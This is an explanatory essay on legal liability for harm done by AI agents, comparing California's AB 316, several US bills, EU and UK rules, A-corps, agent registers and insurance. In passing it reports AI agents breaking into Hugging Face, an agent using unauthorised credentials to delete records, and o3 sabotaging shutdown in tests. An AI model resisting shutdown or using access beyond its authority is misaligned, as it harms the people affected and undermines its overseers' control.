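Congress has not passed a law on liability for AI agents, although its members have published several competing bills since 2025. California has enacted a short statute, and Britain has written a full set of rules for self-driving vehicles. These measures differ mainly in how much a victim still has to prove. The mildest only stop the defendant from making one argument, while the most demanding hold a developer liable no matter how careful it was.

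### Removing a defence

The mildest of these rules is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and forbids them to argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the supporters. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

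The statute creates no new claim. A supplier suing in California must still prove negligence or a defective product, and the same companies are liable for the same kinds of harm as before. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that some other "person or entity" was at fault.

Defendants could use those exceptions to make much of the argument that AB 316 forbids. The car-hire firm could not tell the jury that the agent, rather than the firm, deleted the supplier's records. But it could make the very similar point that no reasonable firm would have expected invoice software to use an old login. AB 316 is most naturally read to mean that an agent's independence does not by itself break the chain of causation, but an unforeseeable act still might. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law already provides roughly that. On this reading, AB 316 would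 matter most when the harm was foreseeable and the defendant hoped that jurors would blame the AI anyway. It probably also stops a jury from assigning the AI a percentage of the fault and reducing the companies' shares to match.

### Defining reasonable care

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that a company can break it without intending a break-in. Hawley's press release of 1 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act, which is not law. It has separate tests for operators, who are roughly the deployers, and for developers. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, summarises them:

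- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, of its system's capabilities.

The liability would be civil and criminal. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

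The legal standard for developers resembles negligence. The developer in the hypothetical case knew from its tests that the model misused logins, so the dispute would be about the safeguards. But "reason to know" is a harsh standard for a crime, because serious crimes usually require at least recklessness. An engineer could be convicted under this wording for missing a report that others in the field had read. Congress could keep the standard for damages and require actual knowledge for prosecutions.

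It is less clear how a court would apply the test for operators. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk, and the law does not treat software as having a state of mind. Roll Call describes the plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment", which suggests that the operator must be the one who was reckless. If so, the car-hire firm would not be liable unless somebody there knew that the agent might look for logins.

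The bill's remedy could help the supplier more than either test. Losses under the hacking statute already include the cost of restoring data and revenue lost while a service is interrupted. A supplier that proved a violation could claim both without persuading a court that its records were property.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department lawyer who would not use the present statute against AI companies, is unsure that amending it would help. He told Johnson that such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. That is a reasonable drafting concern, but Congress could address it by requiring anyone who releases software with known hacking abilities to have reasonable safeguards, whether or not the software is AI.

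Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different duty of care, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Cruz has described the risks as biological or nuclear, so the duty would not help a supplier whose records were deleted.

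Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, is broader. It would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Classifying AI as a product

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would settle two questions that American courts have left open. It would classify AI systems as products, and it would define a product's design to include its training, its training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it. Under the bill, the developer in the invented case could not argue that nobody had designed the model's tendency to use stray logins.

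A claimant could sue a developer for negligence in a product's design or warnings, or for breaking an express promise about the product. A developer could also be held strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

For a negligence claim over a defective design, the bill would usually require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It does not repeat this requirement for strict liability claims, so courts would have to decide whether a claimant who cannot name a better design can still win under strict liability. That may be the most important question for AI agents. The bill would also help claimants with proof by letting a court infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

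Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and device litigation, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission matters little for AI agents, which seldom fail because one copy differs from the rest. Bexis also objects that the bill's findings about harm to teenagers draw on chatbot suits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. But a legislature can act without a verdict, and most of the bill restates doctrines that courts have used for decades.

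The bill's definition of harm is a bigger departure because it includes "financial or reputational injury". Claimants could recover purely financial losses, which negligence and product liability law now usually exclude. This would fill the gap that matters most for office agents, but it would also expose developers to suits over many ordinary commercial disappointments.

A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. A court would have to dismiss any other deployer from a case if the developer was before the court and able to pay. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could only try to recover the money later. Developers could not unreasonably limit this liability through their contracts with deployers.

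The supplier in the invented case might still have no right to sue. The bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a person includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue gives it only to attorneys general, "an individual" and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. The sponsors probably did not mean to exclude companies, and changing a word or two would fix this.

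Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would cover any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to the sponsors' summary. That might compensate past victims, but it cannot deter conduct that has already happened. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would work in the opposite direction, shielding developers from liability when a licensed professional uses their products.

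### Strict liability for developers

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed extending liability beyond defective products. The release carried by Targeted News Service on 7 October 2026 describes her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, an early text that a member publishes for comment. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make suing easier for third parties. On that description, the developer's care alone would not defeat the invented supplier's claim.

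The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would reserve strict liability for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that state legislatures can copy, so it has no force unless a state enacts it. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, to train a model. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of thought and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill applies only if a model causes at least one of the following:

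- the death of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months

Victims would not have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. They could recover their full damages from any developer in the chain that produced the model, and the developers would then split the cost according to their contributions. Deployers, cloud providers, universities and users would be exempt from this liability but not from existing law. A developer could not use a contract to make any of them pay its share.

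The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. The analogy is good on one point, because reasonable care may not eliminate the risk of a catastrophe. But courts also traditionally weigh an activity's value to the community, which the bill's findings leave out, though a legislature is free to weigh that value differently.

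Oddly, the threshold would make a victim's rights depend on how much others had lost. A single loss of $2 million falls far below it. If copies of the same agent caused that loss at 1,000 companies in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all $2 billion. At 400 companies, the total would be $800 million and the bill would not apply. The threshold does keep ordinary accidents out of the regime, reserving it for losses too large for most companies to pay.

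The bill also needs redrafting on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It makes their developers strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. The general rule has no foreseeability requirement or time limit, so a court could conclude that a developer faces less liability for a model it can no longer recall than for one on its own servers.

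Paul Ohm proposed an intermediate approach at the Senate hearing in September. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death connected with a cyber incident. For other losses, Ohm suggested that Congress give victims of an AI agent's cyberattack a right to sue under the hacking statute. Strict liability would apply if a hospital patient died because an agent had shut down the emergency room, but the supplier would have to rely on the proposed right to sue.

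### Duties to users

Senator Mark Warner's bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) dates the first version to 29 June. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the *AI AGENT Act*, a bill summarised by Senator Warner's office, agents on a register kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would get guaranteed, secure access to certain large online platforms. In return, they would have "a duty of loyalty to their user" and would have to protect the user's data and show other websites that they had valid authorisation. The company providing the agent would have to answer for these duties.

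Under such a law, a shopping agent that secretly favoured retailers who paid its maker would be in breach. Amazon could also have less power to shut out a registered assistant like Perplexity's, depending on which platforms the access rules covered. The supplier would gain much less, because the summary describes enforcement through the register and does not mention damages, and because the invoice agent was not disloyal to its user. The requirement for valid authorisation might still have helped the supplier indirectly if it had led the software company to stop the agent from using credentials nobody had given it.

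### Easing the burden of proof

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove the causal link. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability and would not have changed who was liable.

If the supplier had shown that the software company broke a duty meant to prevent unauthorised access, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the agent's act, provided that the breach had probably influenced the act and the act had caused the loss. The company could have tried to rebut this presumption. EU law would probably not class an invoice agent as high-risk, and for systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence, but only about high-risk systems.

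The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so that October. In its work programme, the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made another law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would leave companies and victims facing different rules in each country.

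Voss had a point, because the two directives were meant for different claims. The product directive covers only natural persons, while the withdrawn one would also have covered businesses. Without it, a company like the supplier is left with whatever help national negligence law provides. But the withdrawn directive still required claimants to establish fault, so it would not have helped anyone harmed by an agent whose makers and users had all been careful.

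### A complete regime for self-driving vehicles

Britain went much further for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer must cover death, injury and most property damage, but not damage to the vehicle itself. It can then claim the money back from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

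Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must also get a regulator's authorisation and take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act's safety principles must aim to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The insurer-pays rule has been in force since 2021 for vehicles the government recognises as self-driving. The government plans to complete the rest of the regime in the second half of 2027.

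The two Acts shift the problem of proof to the insurer, which must still show negligence or a defective product to recover its money from the manufacturer.

The regime would be hard to copy for office agents. Every car on the road has a registration and an insurer, its driving system is either on or off, and judges have a century of cases on careful driving. A firm can deploy an invoice agent in an afternoon without telling anyone, and there is no comparable standard for how the agent should behave when it is blocked.

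### The case for existing law

The White House opposes new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would be more effective (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc).

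There is a good case for relying on courts, because they decide on the facts of real accidents and a general duty of care goes out of date more slowly than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which developers may learn to stay below. Ohm praises the common law's flexibility and also calls for strict liability. These positions are consistent because judges can decide what a careful developer would have done but are unlikely to abandon the requirement of care.

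Existing law makes developers liable only for what they build carelessly or, if a court treats AI as a product, for what they build defectively. The rule Bessent described, under which developers would answer for what their models do even without carelessness or a defect, would be new and would look a lot like Trahan's draft. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

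The administration has also put pressure on companies directly, rather than leaving everything to private lawsuits. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must immediately disclose incidents and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". A victim could cite such a commitment as evidence of what careful companies do, but could not sue to enforce it.

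Other opponents fear losing ground to China. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst accepted that AI creates fears but said that the country must keep developing it and not fall behind. Rick Scott made a similar argument, Roll Call reports. Paying damages leaves a company with less money for research, and a Chinese developer with no American assets may never pay an American judgment. But the AI LEAD Act's provisions on deployers partly address this concern. An American firm that used such a developer's model might have to pay in its place, which would give the firm a reason to choose a developer that courts can reach. A law that imposed strict liability only on developers would be more open to the objection.

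### The FTC and existing consumer law

Regulators are already investigating AI companies under existing law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI on 30 September, Mills reports.

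The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency does not have to prove intent, a requirement that is the main weakness of the hacking statute. If a company had promised that its agents could not leave a test environment, and they could, the promise might also be deceptive.

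The penalties are weaker because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can obtain an order controlling the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company breaks the order. An order lasting many years could matter more to a developer than a fine, but it would not pay for the supplier's records.

### Federal bills and state laws

A federal law could also override existing state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, but the idea has returned in shorter and narrower forms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026). The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would also override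 state AI laws.

Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow 50 sets of state rules, but it is weaker for liability than for testing or disclosure, because they already sell cars and medicines under 50 versions of negligence law. A federal override of state AI laws might also remove California's AB 316, which mentions AI, but leave the ordinary negligence claims to which it applies. Defendants in California could then argue again that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

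The liability bills would displace less state law. The U.S. Senate text of the AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it and would let states adopt stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg find a similar allowance in Blackburn's draft, which is hard to reconcile with its aim of a single federal rulebook.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Bills that the present Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Durbin did not seek re-election, so the AI LEAD Act needs a new Democratic sponsor. Trahan's prospects have improved because she sits on the House committee that handles AI bills, which her party will control. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also has a plan for catastrophic risks, published on the same day as the CLAIM Act,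 according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A federal liability law is still unlikely soon, because President Trump can veto a bill and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trahan's two drafts suggest one possible compromise, in which companies would accept stricter liability in exchange for a single national rulebook. Liability legislation also has at least one determined Republican supporter in Hawley, who backs two of the bills.

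### Four rules and the deleted records

Suppose the supplier sues in California, and the three proposals below had become law before the invoice agent deleted its records. The Hawley-Murphy bill refers to "AI agent developers", which could mean the software company as well as the company that trained the model. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer clearly covers both.

| Rule | Who might pay the $2 million | What the supplier must prove | Main obstacle |
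|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (in force) | Any of the three companies that was careless, most likely the car-hire firm | Negligence, as before | The rule against purely financial loss |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | The software company or the developer; the car-hire firm only if it knew of the risk | That the company lacked reasonable safeguards and had reason to know the agent could hack | A company with reasonable safeguards owes nothing |
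| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | The software company or the developer | A careless design or warning, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | The right to sue may belong only to human beings |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (proposed) | Nobody, unless the developer's models did more than $1 billion of property damage in 12 months | That the model caused the harm | It would take more than 500 losses of this size |

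## Should AI agents have a legal identity or compulsory insurance?

The liability rules enacted or proposed so far help the supplier only if it knows whom to sue and the defendant can pay. Some scholars would give AI agents a legal identity, so that victims could trace an agent's actions and claim against assets set aside for it. Others would require AI companies to carry insurance.

### Which agent did it?

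Five days after Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide one when the analysis was published.

Those agents all belonged to one company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder hypothetical case, set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out small agents that run on a third model. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the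 agent named in the logs.

Even counting the agents in this story is hard. The 17 copies started out identical, but each now has its own task and memory. A copy told to book a flight to Istanbul may work against one told to book a flight to Copenhagen. An agent that runs for months may also end up with a new model, new instructions and new memories, with no obvious point when it became a different agent.

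Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action to a person or company that a court can hold responsible, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts copies and sub-agents into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself. They compare AI copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna for what Betty does will not change how Betty behaves if Betty does not care about Anna.

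They want thick identity as well as thin because a company can train and instruct an agent carefully and still not foresee what it will do.

### Companies run by AI

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold money, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI manager would start with a secret digital key and use it to issue narrower permissions. One copy of the AI might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

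A national register would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys that match its secret keys, so a bank could check a signature in a fraction of a second. Eventually the law would require agents doing significant business to act through an A-corp, and require the businesses they dealt with to check that they did.

Legal identity for AI agents has some precedent. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by computer code, although Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on algorithms running businesses, arguing that criminals would gain most from them. Public registers of owners address part of this concern, but only if criminals cannot register in a country that does not require them to disclose ownership.

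### Would losing money discipline an AI?

Arbel and colleagues reason that an AI agent needs computing power to run and usually needs money to achieve anything, so if a court took some of an A-corp's assets because it had committed a tort, the AI in charge would be less able to pursue its goals. An AI that anticipated this would take care to avoid torts even if it had no respect for the law. It would also share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money and close. Thick identity would then emerge without anyone having to count agents.

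There is some evidence that models respond to consequences described in their instructions. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that they would never run again. But that threat is far more immediate than a possible lawsuit next year. An invoice agent trying to settle one invoice tonight has little reason to protect assets it will not need tomorrow. Agents can also misjudge incentives. Many of the agents at Hugging Face were wrong about how OpenAI would mark the test, and agents could be just as wrong about the law.

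Arbel and colleagues also concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's could take all the assets out of the company and close it. They reply that a sensible owner might pay productive AIs a salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. Without such a salary, damages would mainly hurt the human owner, whom the law can already deter. But an AI that receives one might put its own interests ahead of its owner's, which was Kolt's objection to agents that care about money.

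Closing an A-corp also does nothing to the model that ran it, which may be running thousands of other A-corps. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to find the people responsible than as a way to control how software behaves.

### Could owners cap what they pay?

The owners of an A-corp, like ordinary shareholders, would usually lose only what they had invested. A firm could put $50,000 into an A-corp, give it a risky job and leave any victims to share the $50,000.

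Arbel and colleagues defend this limit because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and because making owners pay more would not prevent harm that no owner could have prevented. Owners who ordered the harm or carelessly built a dangerous system would still be personally liable. Courts could also make owners pay an A-corp's debts ("pierce the corporate veil") if the owners had mixed its money with their own or given it far too little. If these safeguards proved inadequate, legislatures could remove the limit.

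This depends heavily on courts' willingness to pierce the veil. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. One of the cabs severely injured a pedestrian, but the state's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable merely because his companies had so little. An A-corp would probably be cheaper to set up than a taxi company. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to stop owners from creating one for every agent, but a high minimum for capital or insurance would be a more reliable safeguard.

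### Legal personhood for AI

An A-corp would be a legal person, but the AI running it would not. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider going further and making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

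Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional legal personhood from legal identity, two ideas that this debate often confuses. Fictional legal persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them. Legal identity belongs to human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they are, and it brings basic rights such as freedom from slavery. When a country makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. An A-corp would similarly be an organisation with rights and duties concerning its AI.

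Alexander and colleagues find that the law treats AI as an object wherever it has addressed the question. They think this treatment could become hard to maintain for some advanced systems, for example if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money. But legal identity would do little for accident victims, because an AI with rights but no assets cannot pay damages.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. These laws would not obviously prevent an A-corp, since its owners are human, but opponents could argue that allowing a company to have only AI managers amounts to granting AI legal personhood.

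### Registering agents

A register can identify AI agents without making them legal persons, as number plates identify cars. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would be a step towards such a register. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill would give the government's standards agency a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push for federal contractors to meet them.

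A voluntary scheme will mostly attract organisations that are already careful. Arbel and colleagues give good reasons for making registration compulsory: accident victims never get a chance to check who is behind an agent, and some businesses would rather not know. Lawmakers could require registration and borrow the A-corp's digital signatures without adopting its limit on liability.

Registration works less well when an agent uses someone else's credentials. The supplier's records would show the old login, not the invoice agent's registered key. The supplier would need the car-hire firm's logs to prove that the agent had used that login.

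### How premiums can reward safety

A liability insurer pays what its customer owes to others and charges a premium based on the expected claims. Suppose the car-hire firm runs its invoice agent 1,000 times a year and has to pay for every failure. At the earlier estimate of $20 per run, an insurer would charge at least $20,000 a year. A confirmation step that stopped nine failures in ten would reduce the expected claims to $2,000. The insurer could then lower the premium by up to $18,000, and the step would cost the firm about $100.

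This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm takes the step. Otherwise it must charge careful and careless firms the same premium, which gives careful firms less reason to buy insurance and insured firms less reason to take care.

Insurers have sometimes improved safety a great deal. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) recounts how fire insurers in 1894 backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Cyber insurance has been less encouraging. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security. The insurers may even have helped finance attackers by reimbursing ransom payments.

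### Missing data and shared failures

Insurers normally set premiums using records of past claims. For AI, the records are short and the losses vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. The problems included how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI and the size of the largest possible loss.

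Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any history of losses. Insurers could base AI premiums on a model's safety evaluations, the computing power used to train it and how widely people use it, and charge more when the risk was hard to judge. Developers would then save money by making their models easier to test. This is a reasonable answer for moderate harms. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's, which would help insurers set premiums more accurately.

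Even with better data, insurers would still face losses that happen together. If one insurer covered all 1,000 firms in the earlier example, a faulty update to their shared agent would cost the insurer $2 billion at once. Premiums that matched the average claims, $2,000 per firm a year, would take 1,000 years to raise that much.

Governments have stepped in when private insurers could not bear such losses. Congress created a backstop for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare one for AI. CSIS acknowledges that nuclear reactors are few and easy to find, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. Officials would find it harder to decide which of those losses belonged to a single catastrophe.

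### The exclusions of 2026

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, so they may cover the harm it causes even though insurers did not price the risk. Insurers call this "silent AI". In a July 2026 report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that silent cover accounted for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

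Insurers now have standard wording to remove that cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes from a general liability policy:

| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
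|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions define generative AI to include any trained system that can "create content or responses", including code, which would cover an invoice agent built on a language model. One of them, CG 40 48, excludes harm "arising out of" such a system (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025), and American courts often read that phrase broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which a claimant could trigger just by alleging that AI was involved.

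CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, but insurers may not use the exclusions. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. In July a man who helped write the standard exclusion forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Customers may also resist exclusions, since AI is now part of so much ordinary work. Anat Lior told Insurance Business that insurers could adapt existing cover as they come to understand the technology better.

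These forms may matter little to the car-hire firm, because general liability policies mostly stopped covering lost data years ago. Cyber policies are more relevant, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI. But these policies usually require a security breach, and nobody broke into the car-hire firm's systems, so its policy might not cover the deletion. The supplier's policy probably would, because an outsider's software broke into the supplier's systems.

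The gap may widen, since the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

### New policies for AI agents

Some specialist insurers now sell cover for AI. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, either of which would easily cover the loss of the deleted records. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If that works, it would address the information problem, because the insurer would see what the agents were doing.

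The new policies do not always meet the needs of businesses. CSIS notes that the insurer AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policy in 2024 for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for those that use services such as ChatGPT. No insurer will sell the largest developers enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, much less than it could owe if it lost the biggest claims against it.

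### Should insurance be compulsory?

Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. No American law appears to require similar coverage for AI agents that do office work.

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, and the insurers would assess the models. Weil prefers this to licensed safety auditors whom developers choose and pay, because those auditors have a reason to be lenient, while an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, like that required for nuclear power.

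If no insurer would sell the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil accepts that a developer who can't afford the premium should slow down or change course. That is fair if the price reflects real danger, but less fair if it mostly reflects a lack of data, so a legislature should probably start by requiring only a modest amount of cover.

Compulsory insurance also does little about the worst catastrophes. An insurer has no reason to charge for the part of a loss beyond the point where it would go bankrupt. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must. Developers would then have a reason to care about their rivals' safety as well as their own.

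### Would the supplier get its $2 million?

The supplier could probably identify the car-hire firm without a register, by looking up whose login the agent had used. If the firm was careless and its insurance covered the deletion, the insurer would pay. If the policy excluded AI, the firm would owe the same amount but have to pay it itself.

Liability insurance covers only what the customer owes, so it would pay nothing if everyone had been careful. The supplier could then claim on its own cyber policy without proving fault. But the supplier would have paid for protection against another company's agent, and the car-hire firm would have no extra reason to be careful.

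An A-corp would help more in that situation. The agent's acts would count as the A-corp's, so the supplier could sue the A-corp even if no human had done anything wrong, provided the court was willing to treat an AI's act as a tort. If the A-corp had $100,000, the supplier would recover 5 per cent of its loss. It would recover nothing under present law, and everything from the car-hire firm under Lior's version of vicarious liability. If the law also required the A-corp to carry $2 million of insurance that covered the deletion, the supplier could recover in full.

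## Which rules give developers a reason to build aligned agents?

How much developers spend on making agents safer depends partly on who pays when the agents do harm. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s for drivers, factories and power stations, and their standard model fits AI developers fairly well. In that model, strict liability gives developers the best reason to do alignment work that a court could never check, but only if victims can win their cases and the developer can afford to pay them.

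### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp, and the accident would cause a loss of H. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of Δp × H, so society gains if c is smaller than that.

A developer that cares only about money does a different sum. Under strict liability it may bear only a share of the loss, s, because other companies bear the rest. Victims may sue it successfully only some of the time, with probability d. It also cannot pay out more than its assets, A. The safeguard therefore saves the developer

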